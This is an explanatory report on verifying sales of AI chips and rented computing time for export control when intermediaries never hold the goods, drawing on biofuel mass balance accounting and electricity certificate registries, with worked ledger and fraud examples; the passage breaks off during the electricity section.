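# Verifying AI chip sales and cloud computing when intermediaries never hold the goods

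## Who sells AI chips and computing time without holding them

AI chips are processors built for the huge volume of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls that determine who abroad may have the most powerful ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, BIS greatly expanded the licensing requirements for AI chips in October 2022, particularly for sales to China and to companies headquartered there. To enforce such rules, officials have to know who ends up with the chips or gets to use them.

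Sales of AI chips and computing time are hard to verify, partly because many companies in the trade never touch a chip. An intermediary is a company that arranges, buys or resells chips or computing time between the maker and the final user. It may buy chips and have them shipped straight from the factory to someone else's building, own servers that none of its staff have seen, or rent computing time from one cloud company and resell it to another. Such a company has no warehouse to inspect, so officials learn about it mostly from declarations, which are statements to a regulator, supplier or auditor about who owns, holds or uses the chips or computing time.

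Biofuel traders, electricity suppliers and owners of stored uranium also deal in goods they do not handle, and each trade has its own way of keeping records of them. Whether similar records would work for AI chips depends on exactly what is transferred.

### One server, several owners

AI chip designers can sell directly to the companies that will run their chips, but Nvidia often reaches its final customers through server manufacturers or other distributors, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chip market. In one possible sale, an American company designs the chips, and contractors in Taiwan fabricate and package them. A Taiwanese server maker buys eight of the chips, builds them into a server and sells it to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells it to a reseller in Dubai, which already has a buyer, an Irish investment company set up to own computing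 equipment. The crate goes from the factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia without the distributor or the reseller opening it.

The Irish company has no engineers. It leases the server to a cloud company in Singapore, whose staff administer it from their own offices, and the cloud company rents the computing power to a software company in Indonesia. Title, possession, control and use of the server are now split among different companies. Title is legal ownership. Possession means having the server in one's building or hands. Control is the power to decide what software runs on the server and who may log in, and use belongs to the company whose work the server does.

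| Stage | Title | Possession | Control | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips awaiting sale | Designer, US | Packaging contractor, Taiwan | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Server built | Server maker, Taiwan | Server maker, Taiwan | Server maker, Taiwan | Nobody yet |
| Server sold on before delivery | Distributor, Singapore, then reseller, Dubai | Server maker, then a freight carrier | Nobody | Nobody yet |
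| Server installed | Investment company, Ireland | Data-centre operator, Malaysia | Cloud company, Singapore | Nobody yet |
| Computing power rented out | Investment company, Ireland | Data-centre operator, Malaysia | Cloud company, Singapore | Software company, Indonesia |

The companies in the table are invented, but it is common for one company to own chips and another to use them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their computing power from cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major AI developer that owned most of the computing power it used. Even the cloud companies do not always own what they rent out. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller AI clouds and provides it to its own customers. A data-centre developer or outside investors may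 co-own chips through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists to hold one asset), and lenders may have a claim on the machines as collateral. Epoch AI assigns each chip to an owner without strict legal criteria. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes its estimates of who uses the chips as distinct from its ownership figures.

A chip designer has only limited information about its end customers. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual filing for the year to January 2026, separates direct customers, which buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, which buy through direct customers. Nvidia sorts its revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere else. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan brought in $42.3 billion of its $215.9 billion in revenue. Nvidia has to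 estimate where the end customers behind those sales are, and it attributes 76% of its data-centre revenue from the Taiwan-based customers to end customers in the United States and Europe.

Chip vendors book revenue when they deliver chips to their immediate customer. If that customer is a server assembler, the sale appears in the accounts before the server is built, and installation takes weeks or months more.

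### Hardware and computing time

The first of the two things sold along this chain is hardware. A server has a serial number, and its owner can count it, store it for a year and ship it back. Customs can record it each time it crosses a border. This makes it possible to do a material balance, which compares opening stock plus receipts minus shipments with a physical count. If the records show twenty servers and an inspector finds fourteen, six are missing.

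The other is computing time, which companies commonly rent by the chip-hour, one chip for one hour. The eight-chip server yields 192 chip-hours a day. If the cloud company sells only 150 of them on a Tuesday, the other 42 are lost because they can't be stored. There is no opening or closing stock to count, and no crate crosses the border. The cloud company still cannot deliver more chip-hours than its number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period, so a claim to have delivered 250 from this server in a day must be wrong. But this limit applies only to the quantity, and an export regulator mostly wants to know about the customer.

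For a long time US law also focused on physical transfer, so exporting a chip could require a licence, but renting out its computing power was a service that did not. BIS found in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the export rules, and repeated this finding in an opinion on cloud-based software (BIS, 2014). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS has since changed its approach to the largest arrangements. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that, under a rule of 19 November 2026, supplying hardware for remote access by companies from China and certain other countries requires a licence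 above a set amount of computing power.

### What an exporter has to declare

An export licence is permission from BIS for a particular transaction. Whether a seller needs one generally depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it and for what, as Morrison Foerster summarise the rules. For AI chips the first of these comes down largely to a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

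TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third, a basic step in AI arithmetic. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts that step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works fast on short, imprecise numbers. If a chip's TPP differs across bit lengths, the highest value counts.

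A TPP of 4,800 puts a chip in the most tightly controlled class of processors. Chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more can fall into the same class if their performance per unit of area is high enough. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that 12 million TPP, the threshold in the November rule, equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. That is roughly 16,000 TPP per chip, or 128,000 for an eight-chip server. Because TPP adds up across chips, BIS can use the same unit for a single processor and a whole data centre.

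Under the BIS regulations in force in August 2026, an applicant for an AI chip licence had to state the total TPP, attach a purchase order or equivalent contract, and name the parties. The four relations from the table are hard to match to the parties BIS defines. These are a purchaser, who enters into the transaction; an intermediate consignee, who takes possession as an agent in order to pass the goods on; an ultimate consignee, the principal party abroad who receives them; and an end-user, who "receives and ultimately uses" them. The Indonesian software company fits none of these definitions, since it uses the server but receives nothing. Read literally, the definition makes the cloud company or the data-centre operator the end-user. For rented computing, it is more useful to define the end user more widely, as the company that finally uses the chip or the computing time, whoever signed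 the contract.

Exports that need no licence leave even less of a record. The trade-software company Shipping Solutions notes that the electronic filing for US exports, unlike most licences, has no entry for the purchaser or the end user. The exporter can't always find out who they are, either. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) describes a foreign reseller that refuses, for competitive reasons, to name its customers. Asking shows diligence, but the exporter may not get an answer. Such refusals are normal, because a manufacturer that knows a distributor's customers could sell to them directly. The exporter therefore can't tell from the refusal alone whether a reseller is hiding something.

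The licence requirement for advanced chips depends on the chip's location and also on the buyer's nationality, which possession and use do not reveal. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement applies worldwide to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, and to companies whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters there (discussed in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). A correct Singapore address on a declaration therefore doesn't establish that the sale needs no licence.

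### Five ways to keep track of a good

Other industries also handle goods that pass through many hands, and they share a vocabulary for it. A chain of custody is the record of who owned or held a good at each step from origin to final use. *Chain of custody* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO 22095), sorts these records into five models. An importer with 40 tonnes of coffee from certified organic farms and 60 tonnes of ordinary coffee can illustrate all five.

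Under the identity preserved model, the material comes from a single source and keeps its special characteristics throughout the supply chain. If 40 tonnes of beans come from one farm, the importer stores them separately and sells them under that farm's name. The segregated model allows material from several certified sources to be mixed, but not with anything else. The importer can pour beans from four organic farms into one silo and sell 40 tonnes as organic, but cannot tell which farm any one bag came from.

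The next two models allow mixing with ordinary goods. In controlled blending, the importer mixes all 100 tonnes in a known proportion, so every bag is 40% organic and is labelled as such. In mass balance, the proportion may vary from bag to bag, and the only limit is that the importer's books must show no more than 40 tonnes sold as organic and the rest sold as ordinary. A customer who pays for organic coffee may therefore get a bag with almost no organic beans.

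Book and claim requires no physical link between the certified goods and the buyer's claim. The organic farms sell their 40 tonnes locally as plain coffee and sell certificates for that amount separately. A roaster on another continent buys the certificates, buys ordinary beans from anyone, and claims to have supported 40 tonnes of organic growing. Someone has to cancel the certificates when the roaster makes this claim, so that a second buyer cannot make it too. The book and claim part of ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) calls this retirement.

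ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) already covers intermediaries that never hold the goods. Its part on mass balance counts brokers' activities as mixing even when they don't physically mix anything, so a company can keep a mass balance account without a silo. European biofuel traders operate this way.

AI chips do not fit neatly into the five models. Coffee importers use mass balance because beans get mixed and cannot be sorted afterwards, but each server is a separate, numbered object. In principle, a maker could follow every one under identity preserved, the strictest model. Rented computing is at the other extreme and resembles book and claim, because the contract passes through a chain of resellers while the machine stays where it is. However, no registry issues the hours or cancels them after use, and the ISO standard excludes services as final outputs.

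### Origin and destination

The organic coffee claim is about the past, specifically where the beans came from and how farmers grew them. Buyers pay extra for organic coffee, so a buyer who suspects fraud has a reason to ask questions and keep the certificate.

Export controls require claims about where a chip will go and who will use it. The seller often has to make these claims in advance, based on the buyer's promises. An honest buyer gains little from them beyond permission to receive the goods, while a buyer trying to evade the controls will pay to hide the real destination. In the case against ALX Solutions, a California company, the two defendants allegedly listed freight forwarders, which normally only pass goods along, as the ultimate consignees of AI chips bound for China, according to Morrison Foerster.

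This reversal weakens some of the best controls in the older schemes. UNTP's *Chain of Custody and Mass Balance*, a draft United Nations specification for supply-chain data, describes two kinds of fraud. One is inflation, as when a mill buys 40 tonnes of certified cotton and sells 60 tonnes of certified fabric. Adding up the declared quantities exposes it. The other is substitution, in which ineligible material enters undeclared, so that "no ledger fails to balance" and only physical tests or implausible yields reveal it. Diversion, the delivery of a controlled good to a place or user other than the one declared, resembles substitution because the totals remain correct. For example, a reseller can buy eight chips, declare eight and deliver all eight to an undeclared building.

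A second control is also weaker for servers. UNTP recommends that supplier and buyer both sign for every transfer, because a false entry then needs an accomplice, whose own books must still agree with those of its customers. This works for cotton, which keeps moving towards a shop, but a server stops at the data centre. If the last declared recipient is the accomplice, it has no customers whose purchases must match its records, so somebody has to inspect the site. In such a visit, called an end-use check, officials confirm that the goods are where the buyer's paperwork places them and that the buyer uses them as declared. Physical counts catch what signatures miss, at least for hardware. The open case of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, centres on a comparison of chips imported with chips inspected.

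### Four questions for any declaration

The same questions can be used to compare schemes as different as a biofuel account and a cloud contract. What does the intermediary declare? Who makes the declaration, and what does that company know firsthand? What independent record can somebody check it against? What remains hidden even if the check finds no problems?

The third question is usually the hardest, because many documents that seem to confirm a declaration come from the party that made it. A digital signature does not solve this. According to UNTP, it proves that a given party issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the same party may have issued a contradictory record to someone else. Better evidence comes from records that another institution keeps for its own reasons, such as a port's intake register, a carrier's manifest or a utility's meter readings. Payments can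 also be evidence. In the ALX case, the prosecutors' complaint cited money from a company in China that was not among the listed recipients of the goods.

Some of the questions are much easier to answer than others for the server in Malaysia. The reseller in Dubai declares a delivery address, which it knows only from its buyer and the carrier. Malaysian customs records and the carrier's manifest can confirm that the crate arrived, and an inspector can read the serial number off the machine. An inspector would have to visit again to show that the machine is still there a year later.

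The cloud company in Singapore declares that its customer is the Indonesian software company. It knows who signed the contract and which account logged in. A company register can confirm that the customer exists and perhaps who owns it, and a bank can confirm who paid. The logs of what ran on the server come from the cloud company itself. If the software company passes its computing hours to a third firm, the contract, payment and login can all still be genuine. The electricity meter at the data centre gives an independent reading of how hard the machine worked, but that reading would be the same whoever the work was for.

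## Biofuel traders who hold no stock: mass balance accounts

Traders in certified biofuel also sign declarations about goods they never see. Biodiesel made from used frying oil burns much like biodiesel made from fresh palm oil, and once both are in the same tank nobody can separate them. But under the EU's Renewable Energy Directive, a fuel counts towards renewable energy targets only if it meets criteria on the origin of its raw material and its greenhouse gas savings. Fuel suppliers pay more for fuel that comes with proof that it meets these criteria, so a false document can be worth money even when the fuel itself is fine.

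The European Commission leaves most of the checking to private organisations, which it calls voluntary schemes. Each scheme writes detailed rules that follow EU law, and independent certification bodies audit companies against them. Two of the schemes are ISCC (International Sustainability and Carbon Certification) and RSB (the Roundtable on Sustainable Biomaterials). Both let companies account for fuel by mass balance, so companies may store certified and ordinary fuel in the same tank.

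### Certifying an office

Certification bodies distinguish traders by whether they have storage. SCS Global Services is one such body, and companies use its *ISCC Application* to request a quote. In that form, a "trader" buys and sells certified material without handling it directly, while a "trader with storage" also stores it temporarily.

EU law does not clearly cover a trader that has no storage. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/996* (2022) sets the rules for checking sustainability claims, and its definition of an economic operator mentions traders "in physical possession" of raw material or fuels. The certification schemes cover more traders. ISCC lists traders among the companies that must have a certificate, and RSB (2025) applies its procedure to operators that control certified material legally, physically or both, so even brief ownership of the fuel brings a company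 under RSB's rules. A regulator of AI chips would need a similarly wide definition to cover resellers that only sign contracts.

An ISCC certificate covers a single geographical site, which for a trader is an office. DQS's *ISCC PLUS Certificate* (2025), which the certification body issued to a Hamburg trading company under ISCC's sister scheme, is valid for one year and gives the company's legal address as the place of the audit. At such an address an auditor can examine contracts, invoices and accounts but has no tank to measure. The trader also chooses and pays its certification body, which creates a conflict of interest. The European Commission tries to limit it by requiring accreditation and pointing to practices such as rotating the auditors.

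A sustainability declaration, which EU law calls a proof of sustainability, links one company's books to the next. Each declaration covers a specific quantity of feedstock or fuel. According to GUTcert's *ISCC-EU certification requirements* (2024), each delivery of biomass needs an identifying mark, a weighed or measured quantity, the certificate number on the shipping documents and a greenhouse gas value. A trader receives a declaration with each purchase of certified fuel and writes a new one with each sale. The trader copies most of the new declaration from the one it received, because it has no first-hand knowledge of the farm, the restaurant or the refinery.

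ISCC also requires the buyer to confirm that the supplier's certificate was valid on the day the material physically left, and to check that the declaration is complete and consistent. ISCC publishes valid, suspended and withdrawn certificates on its website, so the first check takes a few minutes. A buyer that has done both checks may treat the material as sustainable without finding out whether the declaration is true.

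RSB requires traders to keep the following for at least five years:

- a list of suppliers of certified material, with copies of their valid certificates
- purchase orders, contracts, invoices, delivery notes and the quantities received
- sales orders, invoices and dispatch records, with dates and customers
- stock records, details of the transporter and, where relevant, the mass balance calculation

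The transporter's details may be the most useful of these to an auditor. A trader without storage can create every other document itself, but the transporter has its own record of what it collected and where it delivered it. ISCC does not require transporters to hold a certificate. Audits of the companies at either end cover their deliveries, so an auditor who wants the transporter's own record has to ask for it.

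### The quarterly balance

Mass balance gives operators considerable freedom in labelling. In one of RSB's examples, an operator mixes equal amounts of refined sunflower and rapeseed oil in a tank, then sells half the mixture as pure sunflower oil and half as pure rapeseed oil. RSB permits this because the two oils belong to the same product group, a set of materials with similar properties that fall under the same EU rules on targets. But the operator may not split up the characteristics of a consignment, for example by combining one batch's favourable origin with another's low emissions on a single declaration.

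The accounts must balance over three months for traders and most other operators, and over twelve for growers and for the first collection points that buy only farm or forest biomass. RSB offers two methods. Under the continuous method, the operator may never deliver more certified material than it has acquired. Under the fixed method, it may run a deficit during the quarter if the account balances by the end. A trader using the fixed method could sell 300 tonnes as certified in January and wait until March to buy the certified fuel that covers the sale. An auditor who checked its books in February would find a shortfall, which the rules allow.

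At the end of the quarter the calculation is

closing balance = opening balance + certified tonnes bought − certified tonnes sold.

A refinery's account has to include a conversion factor, since a tonne of oil yields less than a tonne of fuel, and an inflated factor can hide an excess. A trader processes nothing, so its account should be simpler to check.

The closing balance may not be negative. If it is positive, RSB allows the operator to carry the surplus forward only if the corresponding amount of material is in stock. The amount a trader can take into the next quarter is therefore

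carry-over = the smaller of the closing balance and the physical stock.

A trader without stock may not carry credits forward, so it cannot save up certified status to attach to ordinary fuel later. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 tonnes of certified fuel, sells all of it, and declares only 900 tonnes as certified because one customer didn't need the proof. The trader has a surplus of 100 tonnes on paper but nothing in stock, so the surplus lapses. If it still had 60 tonnes in a tank, it could carry forward 60. RSB wrote its procedure to apply the EU regulation, which binds every recognised scheme, so an ISCC trader should face the same limit.

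A company that keeps fuel in a rented tank is a trader with storage, even if none of its employees has visited the terminal. Under the European Commission's *FAQ* on its biofuel database, the fuel's owner must record stock that a third party stores for it, and the storage facility must appear as a site under the owner's certificate. RSB also requires a written contract with the owner of the storage site.

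The international standard for mass balance that ISO published in January 2026 is more permissive about surpluses. One of its two methods uses credits, which a company records when certified material enters its system and uses up when it labels outgoing material. The credit balance cannot be negative at the end of the period, and credits that are still valid may carry over to the next one. Under the other method, a rolling average, the company must assign everything within the period. A regulator or scheme that adopts the standard chooses the method and the length of the period. The stricter link to physical stock still applies to biofuel that counts towards EU targets.

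ISO is as strict as the biofuel schemes about transfers between companies. Each organisation keeps its own mass balance, and a claim may pass to another organisation only together with the physical material. This rule separates mass balance from book and claim. A mass balance also needs a boundary within which goods mix. ISO accepts a transport process as a boundary and counts transport as a physical link, so a trader with no tank can keep an account for a cargo at sea. ISO has also added standard designations that schemes can use to tell buyers what kind of mass balance lies behind a claim.

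### A ledger with 100 tonnes too many

The following ledger covers one quarter for an invented trader that has no storage. The trader buys 1,000 tonnes of certified biodiesel from supplier A and 500 tonnes of ordinary biodiesel from supplier B. Tanker lorries deliver all of it directly to three buyers. The trader declares 1,100 of the 1,500 tonnes as certified.

| Entry | Certified (tonnes) | Ordinary (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
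|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from supplier A | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Bought from supplier B | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Sold to buyer X | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Sold to buyer Y | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Sold to buyer Z | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Purchases minus sales | −100 | +100 | 0 |

The last column balances. Each lorry delivered the weight on its delivery note, and every buyer got the fuel it paid for. A physical count would find no stock, which is correct for a trader that bought and sold 1,500 tonnes. The fraud shows only in the split between certified and ordinary fuel, because the trader falsely declared 100 tonnes of supplier B's fuel as certified.

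If the trader gives these figures to an auditor, the auditor can find the excess with one subtraction. But a dishonest trader can show the auditor an altered copy of the declaration to buyer Y, with 400 tonnes certified and 100 ordinary. Certified sales then come to 1,000 tonnes, and the account balances. Buyer Y's copy still lists 500 certified tonnes, so the auditor can find the change by comparing the two copies.

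The trader could instead leave the sales alone and forge a declaration from supplier B for 100 tonnes of certified fuel, raising its recorded certified purchases to 1,100 tonnes. All three buyers would confirm their entries, and only supplier B's records would reveal the forgery. Someone therefore has to check the trader's books against those of both its suppliers and its buyers, because checking only with buyers would miss the forged purchase and checking only with suppliers would miss the altered sale.

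Payment records can help expose the altered invoice, because Buyer Y paid the certified price for 500 tonnes and the trader received more money than the invoice accounts for. But the other companies' books are not in the trader's office. Buyer Y may have a different certification body or belong to a different scheme, and ISCC keeps the data companies give it confidential unless the law allows disclosure or the company consents.

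Verification is harder still if the buyer has no certificate, because no scheme audits its books. A trader could export 200 tonnes of certified fuel to a country without mass balance rules, keep the certified status, and attach it to 200 ordinary tonnes at home. RSB therefore requires operators to deduct any delivery to a company outside the schemes from their balance, according to the kind of fuel that physically left. Europalov's *Kontroll av og kriterier for bærekraftig produksjon av biobrensel*, which reproduces the reasoning in the EU regulation, gives exports to countries without mass balance as a reason for such precautions.

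Matching also fails when the counterparty takes part in the fraud. If supplier B issues a false declaration for the 100 tonnes, its books agree with the trader's, and the auditor has to check one company further up the supply chain.

### One database for both sides

An auditor can match only a sample of transactions by hand. The EU has set up the Union Database for Biofuels to put both sides of every transaction in one place. The database is meant to record each sale of feedstock, intermediate product or fuel, from the point of production to the supplier that puts the fuel on the market. According to RSB, each entry includes the material's sustainability characteristics and life-cycle emissions, and any public support for its production.

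The European Commission explains the procedure in its answers to companies, most of which seem to date from around the start of registration in 2024. The seller submits the sale with its proof of sustainability, and the buyer accepts it. If the seller has not marked the proof as complete, the transaction doesn't reach the buyer. Companies can view their available stock at any time. Traders without storage had no opening stock to register on 1 January 2024, so anything they sell as certified must come from purchases recorded in the database.

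In the ledger above, supplier A would submit 1,000 tonnes and the trader would accept them. After the trader sold 600 tonnes to buyer X, 400 certified tonnes would remain for buyer Y. The trader could not forge a purchase from supplier B without access to supplier B's account. It could still give buyer Y a paper declaration for 500 tonnes and register only 400 of them in the database. But according to the Commission, member states cannot count unregistered consignments towards their targets, so buyer Y has good reason to insist on registration.

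The same design should stop two companies from claiming one consignment, because a seller that has passed on a quantity no longer has it to sell. When a supplier uses fuel to meet a national obligation, RSB treats the fuel as withdrawn from the mass balance. Some countries have their own registers, such as Germany's Nabisy, and a supplier could try to use one consignment in two of them. The plan is to link these registers to the EU database so that they all draw on the same entries.

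Introducing the database has taken much longer than planned. The Commission expected companies to join by the end of March 2023. That October, S&P Global (2023) reported that registration would be compulsory from 1 January 2024, but that it was unclear when companies had to start entering transactions. Offshore Energy's *European Commission vows action after concluding probe into Chinese biofuel imports* reports that the Commission later described the system as already functional, while still discussing with member states when full use should become mandatory. In June 2026 FuelsEurope (2026), the European refiners' association, was calling for the database's "swift, successful implementation". Companies use the database, but it does not yet give regulators a complete set of matched accounts.

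Even a complete database would not catch a declaration that was false from the beginning. The system compares declarations with each other, so the false one passes through every later sale without a mismatch. When one company asked how to handle small differences between its own scales and its supplier's, the European Commission answered that the system is "only digitizing the information".

### False from the first entry

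For example, EU rules have given fuel from certain wastes, including used cooking oil, extra credit towards targets, in some countries by counting it twice, so a seller can gain by passing off fresh palm oil as used. The chain starts at thousands of restaurants. According to GUTcert, places of origin sign a self-declaration that can cover up to a year of deliveries, and auditors check only a sample of these places. One collector told the Commission that it had about 3,000 places of origin, so an auditor who visited 50 would see fewer than 2% of them.

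Registration does little to fill this gap. The collector enters the restaurants it collects from in the Union Database, and the European Commission did not require a VAT number for them in the early version. If a restaurant had no trade-register number, the collector could have the system generate one, valid for three months. The Commission also lets the collector combine oil from many restaurants in one entry, since a small kitchen may produce only a few litres a month. These are sensible concessions to small businesses, but they mean the first entry in the chain depends mostly on the collector's word.

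Measuring the carbon-14 in a fuel shows how much of it came from plants, but can't distinguish used frying oil from fresh palm oil, because both came from recent plants. Carbon-14 is a radioactive form of carbon that recently living plants contain and crude oil has long since lost. Refineries that process plant oil together with crude oil have to measure it in their products, at least once every four months under RSB's rules.

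A plausibility calculation can work better. If the collector's 3,000 restaurants each produce 40 litres of waste oil a month, that is 1.44 million litres a year, or roughly 1,300 tonnes. A declaration of 5,000 tonnes would then be suspicious even if all the documents matched. The same reasoning applies to whole regions. The European Biodiesel Board, an industry association, pointed to an abnormal rise in the availability of waste feedstocks and to growing imports from South-East Asia since 2022, according to Agence Europe's *EBB puts forward proposals to ensure that only sustainable biofuels contribute...* Such figures justify an investigation, but they don't identify a false consignment, and European producers have a commercial interest in fewer imports.

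Germany complained to the Commission in 2023 about suspected fraudulent certification and mislabelling of biofuels from China. ENGINE's *European Commission plans measures to strengthen biofuel certification system* reports that the Commission did not confirm fraud but did find "systemic weaknesses in the way certification audits have been conducted". Audits are the one step at which an outsider compares documents with a real plant or supply of oil. The finding does not show how many tonnes, if any, carried false labels. But if the audits were weak, their failure to find fraud is not much evidence that there was none.

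In the United States, Clean Green Fuel sold renewable fuel credits without producing any biodiesel. US refiners and importers must hand in these credits each year, and they can buy them from other companies. Fuel producers generate 1.5 credits for each gallon of biodiesel. Clean Green Fuel's owner, Rodney Hailey of Maryland, sold about 35 million credits, representing about 23 million gallons, for about $9 million. A federal court sentenced him to more than twelve years in prison in 2013.

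Comparing Hailey's books with the buyers' would not have exposed this fraud, because Hailey really had sold the credits and been paid for them. Nobody had to confirm that the plant made fuel before its owner could issue credits. A visit, or a request for records of the oil the plant had bought, would have raised doubts quickly. Refiners that had bought the credits in good faith had to replace them at their own expense. In 2014 the US Environmental Protection Agency introduced a voluntary programme in which independent auditors check producers, so that buyers could choose verified credits.

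### Who should bear the risk

European buyers have had more protection than the American refiners did. Argus Media reports that Germany has proposed a legal basis for ending a good-faith rule that protects companies relying on certificates, and stricter requirements for certification bodies. Without such protection, a buyer that had done all the checks ISCC prescribes could still lose the value of its fuel if a certificate turned out to be false. This would give buyers a reason to ask where the oil came from, and perhaps to avoid suppliers that cannot answer. It would also penalise some buyers for frauds they could not have discovered.

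A second German proposal deals with the origin more directly. Under a draft bill that UFOP welcomes in *Amendment to GHG Quota Act sets precedent for fraud prevention* (2026), biofuel would count towards the country's greenhouse gas quota only with confirmation that the competent authority had been able to inspect on site. The bill would also end double counting, which would remove part of the reward for relabelling fresh oil as waste. UFOP has an interest in the bill because it represents German growers of oil and protein crops, which compete with imported waste oil. Still, a state inspector at the plant would add an observation that doesn't come from the company or an auditor it pays, which neither the ledger nor the database provides.

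ISCC already treated waste as high-risk in its 2021 rules. It does not automatically accept such material from other schemes, and its integrity programme assesses certification bodies and auditors as well as the companies they certify. It has since revised its documents for the EU market, and Biobased Diesel Daily reported that all ISCC EU audits have had to follow the new versions since 21 May 2025. Not all of the revision is a response to fraud, because the new versions also implement changes in the Renewable Energy Directive.

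The Commission is revising Regulation 2022/996, and the industry disagrees about how much checking is reasonable. The European Biodiesel Board wants systematic on-site audits. FuelsEurope prefers targeted audits and better-trained overseers, and it defends mass balance as the cornerstone of EU renewable fuels policy. Neste (2026), a Finnish producer of renewable fuels, supports stronger verification but said the extra auditing, sampling and documentation in a draft it saw in May 2026 was excessive given the number of auditors available. The limited supply of auditors is a real constraint when one collector collects from 3,000 restaurants, but it is a better reason to choose sites by risk than to keep the present sampling, because more paperwork from the same offices would not reveal a false first entry.

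The European Commission had planned to finish the text in early 2026, according to EU Reporter. In August, the gas industry association Eurogas (2026) was still proposing changes to it. The Commission expects to complete the review by the end of the year.

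## Electricity certificates: claims traded apart from the power

The biofuel rules let a company pass on a claim about origin only together with fuel. For electricity, EU law lets producers sell the claim that power is renewable separately from the power, because power from wind farms and gas plants mixes on the grid and nobody can steer a wind farm's output to a particular customer. The claim takes the form of a guarantee of origin, an electronic certificate for one megawatt-hour (MWh), or 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

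Guarantees of origin are a working example of book and claim. ISO published its standard for this model, ISO 22095-3, in January 2026, and gives renewable power in a grid as an example of a good that companies cannot easily keep physically separate. A book and claim system can cover a whole region, network or market, but whoever sets it up has to define where certificates are valid and what they can apply to. Each certificate must be issued for a real quantity of the good, even if the two are traded separately afterwards.

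### From the meter to the cancelled certificate

National registries across Europe follow common rules set by their umbrella organisation, the Association of Issuing Bodies. Its *EECS Domain Protocol for Finextra Oy* (2025) describes how the rules work in Finland, where the company that runs the national transmission grid owns the registry operator, Finextra.

A producer first registers its plant, giving the capacity, the possible fuels and a diagram of every meter and grid connection. An approved auditor can verify the plant on site, though Finextra also accepts other evidence, such as the plant's admission to a state support scheme. In most cases the producer must renew the verification within five years.

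The grid company and the local network operators measure how much electricity the plant delivers after covering its own needs. They also collect these readings to settle accounts between electricity companies. Finextra issues one certificate for each whole megawatt-hour, between the 16th and the 20th of the following month at the earliest. A wind farm that delivered 812.6 MWh in May would get 812 certificates in June, and the remaining 0.6 MWh would carry over to the next month.

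The producer can then transfer the certificates to any other account. They leave the seller's account before they appear in the buyer's, and nobody can transfer them again while they are in transit. A central hub connects the Finnish registry with those of other countries, so a company in another member state can buy certificates from a Finnish wind farm without importing any Finnish power.

An account holder claims the power as renewable by cancelling the certificates, which permanently removes them from circulation. Finnish electricity suppliers must do this by 31 March for the power they sold as renewable or nuclear in the previous calendar year. An uncancelled certificate expires twelve months after the end of its production month. Brokers can therefore save up certificates for a while, unlike biofuel traders without storage.

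### What a broker enters and what the registry already knows

A broker can open an account without a power plant, electricity customers or a meter. It must supply an extract from a company register, the names of its authorised signatories, copies of passports and a completed know-your-customer questionnaire. Finextra checks the applicant against sanctions lists and may refuse it if the tax authorities advise against accepting it or if its aims seem doubtful. The questionnaire is meant to protect the market from value-added tax fraud, and it covers the broker but not the businesses that will eventually use the electricity.

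For a sale, the broker enters which certificates it is transferring and to which account. A cancellation requires more detail, including the purpose, the country and period of consumption, and the name, type and location of the beneficiary (the company that will make the claim). The broker never enters where the power came from. Finextra fixes that information when the certificate is issued, and nobody can change it afterwards except to correct an error. Biofuel traders, by contrast, write a new declaration for every sale, which gives them an opportunity to misstate where the fuel came from.

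Finextra can check most of a certificate's history without asking the broker. The output data come from the network operators, and the registry compares them with the plant's registered capacity. A 10-megawatt wind farm can generate at most 7,440 MWh in a 31-day month, so a reading of 9,000 MWh would fail this check. The registry also shows which account holds each certificate and whether someone has already cancelled it. Finextra keeps these records for at least six years.

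The weak point at the start of the chain is a plant that burns several fuels. The number of certificates is then

certificates = net output in MWh × renewable fuel ÷ total fuel.

If a plant delivers 1,000 MWh and wood provides 60% of its fuel energy, the plant gets 600 certificates. The owner reports the fuel shares and an independent auditor verifies them. The meter would show 1,000 MWh even if the true share of wood were 40%, so someone has to examine the fuel before it burns, as with used cooking oil.

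A second gap arises when certificates are cancelled. Finextra does not have to validate cancellations, so it need not check whether the named beneficiary used the corresponding amount of electricity. The Finnish Energy Authority can check this by demanding information from electricity suppliers, which know how much they sold to whom, but this relies on records outside the certificate registry.

### Two buyers for the same 100 megawatt-hours

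Suppose a small grid has one wind farm and one gas plant, and each generates 100 MWh in May. The wind farm sells its electricity to a bakery and its 100 certificates to a broker. The broker sells the certificates to a dairy and cancels them in the dairy's name. Each business uses 100 MWh, and both have paid for something from the wind farm.

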